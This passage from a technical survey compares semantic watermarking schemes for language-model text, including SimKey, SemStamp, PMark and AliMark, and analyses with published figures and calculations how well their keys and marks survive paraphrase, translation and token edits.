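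*SEAL* (Arabi, Witter and colleagues, 2025), an earlier watermark for images, uses the same SimHash routine without this problem. A diffusion model makes an image by gradually removing noise from a field of random numbers, and *SEAL* uses keys to choose that starting noise. Since the image doesn't exist yet, the generator makes a trial image from the same prompt, captions it and embeds the caption. It then divides the noise into 1,024 patches and seeds each one from its own seven-bit signature. To check an image, the detector captions it, recomputes the patches, runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the original noise, and counts the patches that match.

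Patch 17 always uses instance 17, so the detector doesn't have to guess the instance, and every surviving signature counts as a match. SimHash's match probability falls gradually as the angle grows, but with many patches the detection probability falls steeply. With the threshold set at the number of matches expected for 55°, the binomial formula gives a detection probability of 99.8% at 50° and about 1% at 60° (the paper prints 5%). A text watermark could also tie the index to a token's position, but inserting a single word would then shift every later index.

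### Tests on edited text

Kodama and colleagues tested SimKey with b = 4 and k = 4 on text from two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt was a phrase of three random words. The baseline used the same mark modules but seeded them with an ordinary hash of the preceding tokens. The modules included exponential-minimum sampling, SynthID-Text and WaterMax, a method by Giboulot and Furon that keeps the candidate continuation scoring highest on a hidden random variable.

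On unedited text, SimKey and the baseline gave almost the same p-values at every length. By the calculation above, a baseline with a single key should have done visibly better, so the baseline probably also drew from four keys. The choice of key module also made almost no difference to perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Perplexity did vary with the mark module. It was close to that of unmarked text with exponential-minimum sampling, higher with SynthID-Text and highest with WaterMax.

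For the translation test, two public translation models translated 80 watermarked texts into French and back into English. Two other tests replaced 15 or 30 tokens in each text. The "related" test used the most probable substitute for each token according to BERT, an older language model that predicts hidden words. The "unrelated" test drew substitutes at random from the vocabulary. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR, first for the token hash and then for SimKey.

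| Edit | Exponential-minimum sampling | SynthID-Text | WaterMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French and back | 0.113 → 0.500 | 0.625 → 0.688 | 0.013 → 0.300 |
| 15 related tokens | 0.025 → 0.450 | 0.500 → 0.875 | 0.025 → 0.613 |
| 30 related tokens | 0.063 → 0.325 | 0.288 → 0.800 | 0.013 → 0.375 |
| 15 unrelated tokens | 0.063 → 0.075 | 0.813 → 0.700 | 0.075 → 0.250 |
| 30 unrelated tokens | 0.013 → 0.038 | 0.225 → 0.138 | 0.013 → 0.050 |

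After translation, SimKey raised the number of detected texts from 9 to 40 out of 80 with exponential-minimum sampling and from 1 to 24 with WaterMax. Those gains are too large to be sampling error. The change from 50 to 55 with SynthID-Text, the method Gemini and Claude use, could easily be sampling error. For SynthID-Text, the stronger evidence for SimKey comes from the related replacements, where it raised the number detected from 23 to 64 after 30 tokens had changed.

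The mark module mattered at least as much as the key. With the plain token hash, the number of texts detected after translation rose from 9 to 50 when SynthID-Text replaced exponential-minimum sampling. That gain was larger than any SimKey produced, whichever mark module it was used with.

Another test involved translating increasing numbers of individual tokens into French and back. SimKey again raised the TPR for exponential-minimum sampling and WaterMax, mainly when more tokens were replaced. It did not clearly raise the TPR for SynthID-Text, although the median p-value fell by several orders of magnitude.

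The translation test estimated the false-positive rate from only 120 unmarked texts. A 1% limit therefore allows one false alarm, and the position of the threshold depends on one or two texts. If the threshold was set on those 120 texts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.3% and 4%.

The baseline's results give another reason for caution. A token hash breaks in the same way whatever replaces the token, so the baseline should do equally well with related and unrelated substitutes. With SynthID-Text and 15 replacements, it detected 40 texts with related substitutes and 65 with unrelated ones. The sample of marked texts can't explain a gap that large. An unstable threshold might, or BERT's substitutions may have changed more Llama tokens than intended, because the two models split text differently. Whatever its cause, the gap is about as large as WaterMax's gain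 after translation.

Kodama and colleagues treat the related replacements as edits that keep the meaning, but BERT picks words that fit the context, and these are often not synonyms. In "The council delayed the vote until Friday", a likely substitute for "Friday" is "Monday". SimKey's high scores in these rows therefore show that its keys survive fluent substitutions, some of which probably changed the facts.

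### Unrelated and harmful additions

SimKey is also meant to make the watermark disappear when someone adds unrelated material. With SynthID-Text, it caught fewer texts than the token hash (56 against 65 after 15 random replacements, and 11 against 18 after 30). With WaterMax, it caught more (20 against 6, and 4 against 1). Kodama and colleagues describe the two key modules as degrading similarly, as they had hoped. By their standard, SimKey did slightly better than the token hash with SynthID-Text and worse with WaterMax, though a provider that wants to detect its text under random noise would judge the results the other way round.

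SimKey is motivated by the concern that someone could add harmful text to a marked passage and have a detector attribute the whole to the model. Scattered random tokens do not represent that attack well. Each key depends only on the text before it, so a paragraph added at the end leaves every earlier key unchanged. The new words carry no mark under either key module and dilute the total score equally in both. An insertion in the middle can disturb only the keys that follow it, and if each key comes from eight tokens of context, only those of the next eight tokens. SimKey therefore gives little protection against this attack.

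Arabi and colleagues had a similar problem with images. They pasted a cat into watermarked images and measured how well the detector separated edited images from unedited ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test based on the caption's embedding scored 0.551. Adding a patch-by-patch comparison of the noise, which locates the altered region, raised the score to 0.982. The patch comparison has no obvious equivalent for text except scoring each passage separately, which a detector can do with any key module.

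### The eight-token baseline

The experiments used a context of eight tokens "for all methods and key modules", whereas a token hash usually covers two to four. If an edit replaces 15% of tokens at random, an eight-token hash keeps 23% of the original evidence and a four-token hash keeps 44%. Detection with the eight-token hash therefore requires almost four times as much text for the same confidence.

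Under the same 15% edit, four-bit SimKey outperforms an eight-token hash if the context embeddings move by less than about 50°, but it outperforms a four-token hash only if they move by less than 27°. Both limits are calculated from the collision formula and assume the same number of candidate keys for each method. SimKey may well outperform the four-token hash, but Kodama and colleagues didn't test this.

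However, a shorter hash is easier to reverse-engineer, which makes the watermark easier to forge. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, try to ease this trade-off between robustness and resistance to forgery by building redundancy into the window, so that several tokens can each support detection independently. A fair comparison would therefore match the baseline to SimKey on both properties. An eight-token hash is very hard to tabulate, whereas SimKey with these settings has only 64 possible keys.

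It is less clear how much text SimKey itself embedded. The published algorithm embeds all the preceding tokens in both generation and detection, but the description of the experiments gives an eight-token context. Kodama and colleagues don't mention a window in the README they published with their code. The results most likely come from eight-token contexts, because the description of the experiments is more specific and names the key modules. Checking the functions in the code that generate the seeds would settle the question.

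The two versions would behave differently. Eight tokens may be only a fragment, such as "put off the vote until Friday, and". Substituting one word can change much of its meaning, and adding or deleting words shifts the window. An embedding of the whole preceding text changes much less when a few words change, so its keys should survive paraphrase better. But hundreds of tokens into a document, the next token hardly changes the embedding. The algorithm would then reuse the same four keys for long stretches, which is the repetition that the random index was meant to limit. An unrelated sentence inserted late in the document might also leave the keys unchanged. Results for short contexts are therefore weak evidence for the algorithm as printed.

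### A surviving key on a replaced word

Recovering the key does not help if paraphrasing has removed the word it favoured. Kodama and colleagues list this as a limitation, because SimKey ties the key to the meaning of the text but its mark module still acts on individual tokens.

Suppose the detector recovers a key with probability q and the marked token survives with probability s. If the two events are independent, a share qs of the tokens still carries evidence, and the others behave like unmarked text. Over n tokens the expected signal is proportional to qsn, while the noise grows as √n. The number of standard deviations between marked and unmarked text is therefore proportional to qs√n, and the length needed for a given confidence grows as

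n ∝ 1 / (qs)²

With q = 0.62, the value for four bits at 20°, and s = 0.5, the product is 0.31, and the detector needs about ten times as much text after the paraphrase, or more than 1,000 tokens where 100 were enough before. The lost words account for a factor of 4 and the lost keys for a factor of 2.6.

Under the same assumptions, a one-token hash would need 16 times as much text as before the edit, a four-token hash about 1,000 times and an eight-token hash about 260,000 times. SimKey therefore needs far less text than the longer hashes, but only modestly less than a one-token hash. Trying four indices could reverse that modest advantage. For tokens with probability 0.3, SimKey would need about 37 times as much text as a single-key detector needs on an unedited passage, compared with 16 times for a one-token hash with a single key. SimKey's main benefit would then be its resistance to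 the attacks that make one-token hashes unattractive.

Real edits don't change tokens independently. In the translation test, the eight-token baseline still detected 50 of the 80 SynthID-Text passages. Its keys survive only where eight consecutive tokens are unchanged, so the round trip through French must have left many long stretches intact. In those stretches the keys and the marked tokens survive together, so more evidence remains than the product qs suggests. The intact stretches also made this translation a milder test than a thorough rewrite.

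Kodama and colleagues similarly argue in SimKey's defence that, over a long enough text, some tokens will survive even translation, especially punctuation marks and the names of people and places. This is surely right, and their translation results support it. But these tokens may add less signal than we would expect from their number, because a token's signal depends on its probability p, and a comma, or a name the text has already mentioned, is often easy to predict. With k = 4, a token at p = 0.9 contributes less than a twentieth of the signal of a token at p = 0.1. A name's first appearance can be much harder to predict and so carry more signal.

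The proposed remedy is a semantic mark module, whose key would favour groups of related words instead of exact tokens. If one key favoured both "delayed" and "postponed", swapping them would preserve the evidence. If that raised s from 0.5 to 0.8 while q stayed at 0.62, the text needed would fall from ten times the original length to about four times.

Other watermarks take a similar approach. Li and Tan score each candidate token by how far it would shift the meaning of the preceding context, and use a secret key to guide the choice. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, in *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models*, divide the vocabulary into subsets by topic and select a subset to suit the prompt.

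Kodama and colleagues leave the semantic mark module to future work because they expect it to conflict with the guarantee that the watermark doesn't distort the model's output. This conflict looks avoidable for exponential-minimum sampling. A generator could divide the vocabulary into fixed groups of related words, use the key to choose a group according to its total probability, and then draw a word from that group at random, in proportion to the words' original probabilities. Averaged over keys, every word would keep its original probability. The mark would be weaker, though, because the choice between words in the same group, such as "delayed" and "postponed", would no longer depend on the key.

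## Using the hash to choose whole sentences

A paraphrase can preserve SimKey's key but remove the word that the key favoured. A watermark on whole sentences avoids this mismatch by placing the mark in the sentence's meaning, which a good paraphrase keeps. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed such a watermark in *SEMSTAMP* (conference version 2024). SemStamp uses SimHash to compute a signature for the previous sentence, which determines the valid signatures for the next one. It then applies SimHash to each candidate for the next sentence, and the generator keeps sampling until a candidate has a valid signature.

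### How SemStamp marks a text

The provider first draws three random hyperplanes, which divide the embedding space into eight regions, one for each three-bit signature. The generator then writes each sentence in four steps:

1. It embeds the previous sentence (or the prompt, if there is none yet) and computes its signature.
2. It reads the signature as a number from 0 to 7, multiplies it by a large prime, and uses the product to seed a random choice of two valid regions. It blocks the other six.
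3. It samples a complete candidate for the next sentence from the language model and computes the candidate's signature.
4. It accepts the candidate if it falls in a valid region and is not too close to a hyperplane. Otherwise it samples another. After a preset number of failures it keeps the last candidate, valid or not.

Suppose the previous sentence is "The council delayed the vote until Friday", its signature is 101, and this seed makes 010 and 110 valid. The model might first propose "Members wanted more time to read the budget", with signature 011, which the generator rejects. If the next candidate is "The mayor had asked for the delay", with signature 110, the generator keeps it, and 110 becomes the seed for the sentence after that. (The signatures are invented.)

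An outsider can't repeat this calculation without the hyperplanes and the encoder, which the provider keeps private. The encoder is a standard sentence encoder that outputs 768 numbers. Hou and colleagues trained it further on news sentences and their paraphrases, to make each sentence's cosine similarity to its own paraphrase at least 0.8 higher than its similarity to a random sentence.

The detector splits the text into sentences, uses each sentence to compute the valid regions for the next, and counts the sentences that fall in their valid regions. A sentence written without the key should do so with probability γ = 0.25, so the detector can apply the green-list z-test to sentences instead of tokens. If all ten sentences of a text are valid, z is about 5.5. By the binomial formula, an unmarked ten-sentence text has six or more valid sentences 2% of the time and seven or more 0.4% of the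 time, so the detector must require at least seven to keep its false-positive rate below 1%. A green-list detector would have about 200 tokens to count in a passage of that length, and could still detect the watermark after losing far more of them.

The detector also has to split the text where the generator did. The generator ends a "sentence" at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so many of the units are only clauses.

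### The original results

Hou and colleagues tested SemStamp on passages of about 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small language model, and had three other models paraphrase them one sentence at a time. The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on RealNews, a collection of news articles. The green list is the one-token scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

| Text | Green list | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98.4% | 93.9% |
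| Pegasus paraphrase | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Pegasus paraphrase with few shared word pairs | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Parrot paraphrase | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 paraphrase | 17.4% | 33.9% |

SemStamp did worse than the green list on unedited text. Four sentences in a row would all be valid by chance only 0.4% of the time, so the misses probably come from sentences where the generator ran out of tries or that the detector split differently. The two schemes performed almost equally after an ordinary Pegasus paraphrase. SemStamp did better when the paraphrase shared few adjacent word pairs with the original, which is where a key hashed from the preceding token should fail.

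Hou and colleagues trained the encoder on paraphrases from Pegasus, so the Parrot and GPT-3.5 rows are the fairer test. SemStamp beat the green list in both, but it missed two thirds of the texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. All three paraphrasers are old, so these figures are weak evidence of how SemStamp would perform against a current model.

Unigram, the scheme with one fixed green list, did better than SemStamp in the same experiments. After paraphrasing with Parrot, a marked text outscored an unmarked one 98.9% of the time with Unigram and 93.3% of the time with SemStamp. Hou and colleagues set Unigram aside because someone with access to the detector could recover its list.

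SemStamp has a clear advantage in fluency over the green list. It discards whole sentences without changing the model's token probabilities, and its text had a perplexity of 10.2, compared with 12.2 for the green list and 10.0 for unmarked text.

### What a valid sentence costs

Hou and colleagues report that SemStamp samples 13.8 candidates on average for each sentence it accepts, and that generation at the same settings is 20.9 times slower than without a watermark. Time spent on embedding might explain some of the difference, but more likely both figures are candidate counts from different runs. The paper gives 5.26 as both the slowdown and the number of candidates when the rule about distance from the hyperplanes is not applied. And *k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 20.9 as the number of candidates SemStamp needed per accepted sentence on BookSum, a collection of book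 summaries.

Even 5.26 candidates is more than one would expect with a quarter of the regions valid. If the valid regions hold a share q of the sentences the model might write next, the generator needs 1/q tries on average, which is four if q is always 0.25. But q varies because random hyperplanes divide real text unevenly, and this raises the average number of tries. For example, if q is 0.1 half the time and 0.4 the other half, its average is still 0.25, but the generator needs ten tries in one case and 2.5 in the other, or 6.25 on average. With 16 bits, the number of candidates falls to 4.14 because a quarter of 65,536 small regions usually holds close to a quarter of the sentences.

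The same unevenness distorts the output. *PMARK* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every valid sentence by 1/q, where q is the total probability of the valid regions. If q is 5%, each valid sentence becomes 20 times as likely. The paper also proves that these changes average out over keys only if all eight regions are equally probable.

A provider can generate the candidate sentences in parallel, since they all continue the same text. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

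### Two signatures have to survive

A paraphrase can weaken SemStamp's evidence in two ways. It can move a sentence out of its valid region, and it can change the previous sentence's signature, so that the detector checks the current sentence against the wrong regions.

Hou and colleagues found that, with three bits and no distance rule, 72% of paraphrased sentences kept the signature of the original (a signature consistency of 0.72). The table below gives how often a paraphrased sentence still counts as valid, assuming that every original sentence was valid, that neighbouring signatures change independently, and that the paraphraser does not split, merge or reorder sentences.

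| Previous signature | Own signature | How often | Chance of counting as valid | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.518 | 1 | 0.518 |
| Kept | Changed | 0.202 | 1/7 | 0.029 |
| Changed | Kept or changed | 0.280 | 1/4 | 0.070 |

The 1/7 applies when a paraphrase moves the sentence out of its valid region, because only one of the other seven regions is valid. The products add up to 0.617, so a paraphrased sentence counts as valid about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for unmarked text.

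Paraphrasing reduces the evidence per sentence, measured as the excess over chance, from 0.75 to 0.367. Since z grows with the square root of the number of sentences, the detector needs (0.75/0.367)² ≈ 4.2 times as many sentences. For an expected z of 4, it needs 6 sentences of unedited text but 23 of paraphrased text. A paraphrased ten-sentence text would reach the required seven valid sentences only 43% of the time.

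If the valid regions did not depend on the previous sentence, only a sentence's own signature would matter. The sentence would then count as valid 76% of the time, and the detector would need 12 sentences. Making the regions depend on the previous sentence therefore roughly doubles the length of text required.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for SemStamp as Hou and colleagues ran it, because the distance rule makes signatures more consistent. The signatures of neighbouring sentences may also tend to survive together, if some passages are easier to paraphrase closely than others. If they always survived or changed together, 79% of sentences would count as valid, but a document would also be more likely to lose most of its watermark evidence at once.

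### Fitting the regions to the text

A random hyperplane can split a group of similar sentences. k-SemStamp, the follow-up by Hou and colleagues, is designed to put the boundaries between such groups instead. Before generation, it embeds the sentences of 8,000 paragraphs from the kind of text it is meant to generate and sorts them into eight clusters with k-means, which places each cluster's centre at the average of its members. A sentence's region is the cluster with the nearest centre. Everything else works as in SemStamp, so the key still depends on the previous sentence.

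With the new regions, the TPR on RealNews rose from 33.9% to 55.5% after GPT-3.5 paraphrase, and from 93.9% to 98.1% on unedited text. On BookSum, the generator needed 13.3 candidates per accepted sentence instead of 20.9. But the provider has to know the subject matter in advance, and a general-purpose chatbot has no single domain to fit. On book summaries, the TPR after Pegasus paraphrase was 78.2% when Hou and colleagues used an encoder fitted to news, compared with 94.1% for one fitted to book summaries.

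Later comparisons cast doubt on whether k-SemStamp improves on SemStamp. In tests by Huo and colleagues, which also used OPT-1.3B, BookSum and sentence-by-sentence GPT-3.5 paraphrase, SemStamp detected 79.6% of texts and k-SemStamp 62.1%. SemStamp's result had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs, but SemStamp also did better on web text and with a larger language model. k-SemStamp is also still slow. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), it took about twelve times as long to generate text as a token-level watermark.

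SemaMark, introduced in *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Models against Paraphrasing* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2023), also learns its regions but uses them to mark tokens. It averages the language model's own embeddings of the last 15 tokens, giving more weight to the nearest ones, and a small neural network maps the average to a point on a circle. The circle is divided into four or five equal arcs, and the number of the arc containing the point seeds an ordinary green list. Ren and colleagues trained the network to spread different texts evenly around the circle, because a crowded arc would produce the same green list too often.

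If a circle is divided into five arcs of 72° and a point is equally likely to be anywhere on it, a paraphrase that moves the point by 10° changes the key with probability 10/72, or 14%. To compensate for some of these changes, the detector tries shifting the whole sequence of keys by up to 15 tokens in either direction and keeps the highest z-score. The extra attempts also increase the z-score of unmarked text, so Ren and colleagues raised the expected share of green tokens from 1/4 to 1/3 for detection.

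After translation into another language and back, SemaMark scored a marked text higher than an unmarked one 96.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the best competing scheme. After GPT-3.5 paraphrase, it scored 94.1%, about the same as the 93.9% for Kuditipudi and colleagues' cyclic key list, which doesn't depend on the text. These figures are averages over all thresholds, so they don't give the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

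SemaMark's key still depends on earlier text, and there are at most five different keys. The provider has to train a new network for every language model, and the detector needs that model's embeddings. But generation takes much less computation than with SemStamp because the software never discards a sentence. Like SimKey, SemaMark doesn't help when the paraphraser replaces the green word itself.

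### Matching secret bits

SemStamp scores a sentence by its region as a whole, so a paraphrase that changes just one of the sentence's three bits moves it to a different region and usually removes the evidence of the watermark. PMark (Huo et al.) scores each bit separately and doesn't need valid regions.

PMark fixes four perpendicular vectors and assigns each sentence position four secret bits. For every new sentence, the generator samples 64 candidates, ranks them by their cosine similarity to the first vector, and keeps the upper or lower half, depending on the first secret bit. It repeats this with the other three vectors and bits until four candidates remain, then picks one at random. When the secret bits are random, each candidate has an even chance of surviving each halving, so all 64 are equally likely to be chosen. Averaged over keys, a single sentence therefore keeps its original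 distribution, which SemStamp can't guarantee.

The detector needs the prompt and must sample new candidates from the model to recover the halfway points. Huo and colleagues offer an offline version that sets every halfway point to zero. The sign of each cosine then becomes a SimHash bit, except that the hyperplanes are perpendicular rather than independent. The generator chooses the candidate whose bits match the secret bits most often, and the detector counts matches over the whole text without running the language model.

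Counting bits separately keeps some evidence from a sentence when a paraphrase changes only some of its bits. A consistency of 0.72 for three bits corresponds to a survival rate of about 0.90 per bit, if the bits change independently. At that rate, PMark's offline detector would need 7 paraphrased sentences to reach an expected z of 4, compared with 23 for SemStamp. This calculation assumes that all four bits matched before the paraphrase and that both schemes' embeddings move equally far. PMark's may move further because its encoder lacks the extra training on paraphrases.

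In the BookSum test where SemStamp detected 79.6% of texts, the offline version detected 94.2% and the version that samples again detected 95.4%. When all three were equally detectable on unedited text, SemStamp generated 99 tokens for each token it kept, compared with 12 for the offline version and 16 for the version that samples again.

In PMark's main experiments, the secret bits depend on a sentence's position and not on earlier text, so changing one sentence doesn't disturb the key of the next. But a user who repeats a question gets the same secret bits each time, and the guarantee about the distribution covers only one response. Huo and colleagues describe finding a good source of changing, meaning-based seeds as an open problem. They argue that SemStamp's seeds are not truly random either, because consecutive sentences tend to share a topic.

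### When sentences split or merge

All the sentence-level results so far come from paraphrasers that rewrote one sentence at a time. A chatbot given a whole text may also merge or split sentences. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 whole texts, and most came back with a different number of sentences.

Suppose a paraphraser splits the third of twelve valid sentences in two and changes nothing else. Under SemStamp, the two halves probably have new signatures, and the sentence after them gets a new seed. The other ten sentences keep their evidence, and the expected z falls only from 6.0 to 4.8. PMark assigns secret bits to each position, so the split moves every later sentence to the wrong position. Only the first two sentences still match their bits, and the expected z falls from 6.9 to 1.1. A key that depends on the previous sentence therefore survives a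 single split better than bits assigned by position. It fails after many changes, because each change also removes the evidence from the next sentence. *SAMark* (2026) makes the same criticism of keys taken from preceding sentences.

Huo and colleagues tested a variant of PMark that restores the dependence on earlier text. It embeds the last three sentences together and takes the secret bits from a SimHash of that embedding, the signs of its inner products with four random vectors. A second SimHash, with four different vectors, marks the sentence. After a sentence is split, the key can recover within a few sentences because it no longer depends on counting them.

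In this variant too, both the secret bit and the sentence's own bit need to survive. If only one of them flips, the detector records a mismatch. With a survival rate of 0.90 for each, 82% of the bits agree instead of 90% (81% because both survive and 1% because both flip), and the detector needs about 1.6 times as much text as it would with a fixed key and intact sentence positions.

When GPT-3.5 rewrote whole texts, the variant's TPR at 1% FPR was 75–97% if the detector could sample again and 42–77% offline, across two language models and two data sets. k-SemStamp's stayed below 10%. The samples seem to have been small, since two of the results, 88.46% and 96.15%, are what 23 and 25 detections out of 26 would give.

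Li and colleagues' AliMark keeps the key independent of earlier text and corrects for shifted sentence positions during detection. The provider has one long secret bit sequence, divided into blocks of eight, and each sentence should match the next block. As in offline PMark, a sentence's bits are the signs of its inner products with secret perpendicular vectors. The generator picks whichever of 64 candidate sentences best matches the block. If the bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best candidate would match all eight bits 22% of the time and at least seven 90% of the time. An unmarked sentence matches four on average.

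The detector then aligns the sentences of the text with the blocks of the secret sequence so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Pairing a sentence with a block adds one point for every bit that differs, and skipping a sentence or a block adds eight. If someone has split the third sentence, the detector can skip one of the halves, and every later sentence lines up with its own block again. The detector also tries merging each pair of neighbouring sentences and cutting each sentence in half, which gives 2N versions of a text with N sentences, and keeps the best score. It makes the same number of attempts on unmarked text, so the threshold has to come from the best scores of unmarked texts.

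Li and colleagues compared the schemes on text from OPT-1.3B, this time with GPT-3.5 rewriting whole texts. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). C4 is a collection of web text.

| Scheme | BookSum, unedited | BookSum, Pegasus | BookSum, GPT-3.5 | C4, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 91.4% | 65.8% | 17.0% | 12.7% |
| k-SemStamp | 98.2% | 60.5% | 15.3% | 0.3% |
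| PMark | 97.0% | 82.6% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| AliMark | 100.0% | 93.8% | 60.2% | 36.0% |

AliMark detected twice as many rewritten book summaries as PMark, but it still missed 40% of them and almost two thirds of the web texts. However, PMark did better on C4 after Pegasus paraphrase (78.6% against 69.6%). k-SemStamp's 0.3% looks like a problem with the threshold, because the scheme detected only 23% of unedited C4 text at a 1% FPR but 91% at 5%.

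Published detection rates for SemStamp on BookSum after GPT-3.5 paraphrase range from 17% to almost 80%, all at a 1% false positive rate. The lowest figure is probably so low because Li and colleagues paraphrased whole texts. The others come from sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, but even these range from 46% to almost 80%, so a comparison between schemes means little unless the same experiment tested both.

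AliMark's detection is fast, at about a third of a second for 128 sentences, but generation takes a lot of computation because it needs many candidates for each sentence. Cutting the candidates per sentence from 64 to 8 lowered the TPR on rewritten book summaries from 67% to 30%, even at a 5% FPR. The detector also tries only one split or merge at a time, but a thorough rewrite may contain several. Every text starts at the beginning of the secret sequence, so the first sentence of every response is chosen to match the same eight bits. A random starting point, as in the key list of Kuditipudi and colleagues, would avoid this but lengthen the search.

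## How far paraphrase and translation move an embedding

SimKey and SemStamp both depend on a reworded text keeping nearly the same embedding, and only experiments can show how far rewording moves it. Hou and colleagues measured this indirectly by counting how often a paraphrased sentence kept the original's signature. They tested four signature lengths, with SemStamp's distance rule switched off.

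### The angles behind SemStamp's signatures

If every paraphrase moved its sentence by the same angle θ, a share p = (1 − θ/180°)^b of the signatures would survive. Solving for θ gives an effective angle for each signature length:

θ = 180° × (1 − p^(1/b))

In the table below, the second column holds the measurements by Hou and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated from the formula.

| Bits | Measured consistency | Effective angle | Consistency if every pair were 18.7° apart |
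|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.720 | 18.7° | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.666 | 17.4° | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.508 | 14.6° | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.335 | 11.9° | 0.17 |

The angle in the third column falls from about 19° to 12°. It would be constant if every paraphrase moved its sentence's embedding by the same angle, so some paraphrases probably move it much further than others.

Let x = 1 − θ/180° be the probability that one bit survives for a sentence and its paraphrase. The three-bit consistency is the average of x³ over all pairs, and the sixteen-bit consistency is the average of x¹⁶. Since x¹⁶ = (x³)^(16/3) is a convex function of x³, its average is at least 0.720^(16/3), or 0.17, by Jensen's inequality. The average equals this bound only if every pair has the same angle. The measured sixteen-bit consistency is about twice the bound, so the angles must vary widely if the formula holds.

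A mixture of two angles comes close to matching all four measurements. If half the paraphrases moved their sentence by 5° and half by 35°, the consistencies would be 0.72, 0.66, 0.49 and 0.33. A four-bit key would survive 89% of the time in the first half and 42% in the second, a difference the average doesn't show. Real angles surely form a continuum, but their average can leave out just as much. The same inequality also implies that the mean angle is at least 18.7°. The 12° from the sixteen-bit row therefore underestimates typical movement, because long signatures survive mostly in the pairs that barely moved.

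In an example from Hou and colleagues, the paraphrasing model Pegasus left most of a long quotation unchanged. But it changed a statement that a chief inspector had joined a police force less than a month earlier to say that he "was the chief inspector" of that force. This edit dropped a fact, so a large shift in the embedding would be correct. Some of the lost signatures may therefore reflect changes in meaning rather than encoder failures.

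One weakness of the inversion is that SimHash's formula describes an average over many draws of hyperplanes, while the table gives one number per signature length, with no spread over repeated draws. If one of only three hyperplanes happened to cut through a dense group of news sentences, the three-bit figure would be noticeably lower, and this kind of luck could explain part of the trend. The table also doesn't list the paraphraser that produced the sentences, and the results with GPT-3.5 suggest that a stronger one moves their embeddings further.

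### What fine-tuning can achieve

Hou and colleagues trained their encoder so that a sentence's cosine similarity to its paraphrase would exceed its similarity to a random sentence by at least 0.8. Training stops pulling a paraphrase closer once it meets that target. If the random sentence is at 90°, with a cosine of 0, the paraphrase only has to be within 37°. At 37°, a three-bit signature survives only half the time, so an encoder can meet its training target and still be a poor source of keys. The target would suit a search engine better, because there the paraphrase only has to be closer than everything else.

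Fine-tuning raised signature consistency at every margin that Hou and colleagues tested. But they found fine-tuning "not strong enough" by itself, so SemStamp also rejects sentences whose embeddings fall close to a hyperplane.

A different encoder would probably not remove the spread. Diaa and colleagues used more than one encoder to measure the distances between original and rewritten sentences from 1,024 documents per scheme. Pairs that were far apart under one encoder tended to be far apart under another with a different architecture. How far an embedding moves therefore seems to depend partly on the rewrite itself.

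### When the window covers different words

Watermarks that mark tokens have an additional problem if they embed only the last few tokens, because a longer paraphrase can push relevant content out of that window. In the sentence "The council delayed the vote until Friday, and the mayor apologised", the eight words before "mayor" are "council delayed the vote until Friday, and the". If the sentence is paraphrased as "The council decided that it would put off the vote until the end of the week, and the mayor apologised", those eight words become "until the end of the week, and the". The passage means the same, but the window no longer mentions the council or the vote.

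The window shifts this way whenever a rewrite changes the number of tokens. If a rewrite adds or removes a word at one position in ten, 57% of eight-word windows contain at least one change. Kodama and colleagues used an eight-token context in their experiments, so their keys were exposed to this problem.

Suppose, as a crude model, that an embedding is the average of one vector per word, and that the vectors of different words are perpendicular and equally long. If m of the n words in a window change, the cosine similarity is (n − m)/n. Changing one word in eight then moves the embedding by 29°, and a four-bit key survives half the time. In the example about the mayor, the two windows share only four words ("until", "and" and two uses of "the"), so their embeddings are 60° apart and the key survives 20% of the time. With 200 words of context, changing one word moves the embedding by less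 than 6°, and the key survives 88% of the time. The model exaggerates the effect of synonyms, since a real encoder gives "Friday" and "the end of the week" related vectors. But it shows why an encoder that works well on whole sentences may give unstable keys on fragments.

Experimental evidence on window shift is mixed. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* compares deleting words, which shifts the window, with replacing them in place. The paper's own scheme, which embeds only three tokens of context, had a TPR at 1% FPR of 66% after half the words were deleted and 78% after half the eligible words were replaced. Three other schemes also did worse after deletion than after replacement, but SIR and X-SIR, which process the context in chunks of ten tokens, did somewhat better. Deletion also removes marked tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate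 the effect of the window shift.

### Translation there and back

A text translated into another language and back is in effect a paraphrase in its original language. The encoder still receives text in the language it was trained on, and many names and common words return unchanged. SimKey's gains after translation were measured on text translated into French and back.

A watermark is much harder to detect when the text stays in the language it was translated into. Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested four watermarks in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a marked text outscores an unmarked one, so 0.5 means chance. After one-way translation, the AUC fell as low as 0.55 for the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues,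 and to 0.57 for Unigram between English and Arabic. Each test used only 100 texts, but these figures are so close to chance that a larger sample would hardly change the conclusion.

Unigram's green list never changes, so the detector still has the right key after translation. The watermark failed only because translation removed the marked words. A watermark with a semantic key would have the same problem even if its encoder produced identical embeddings for a sentence and its translation.

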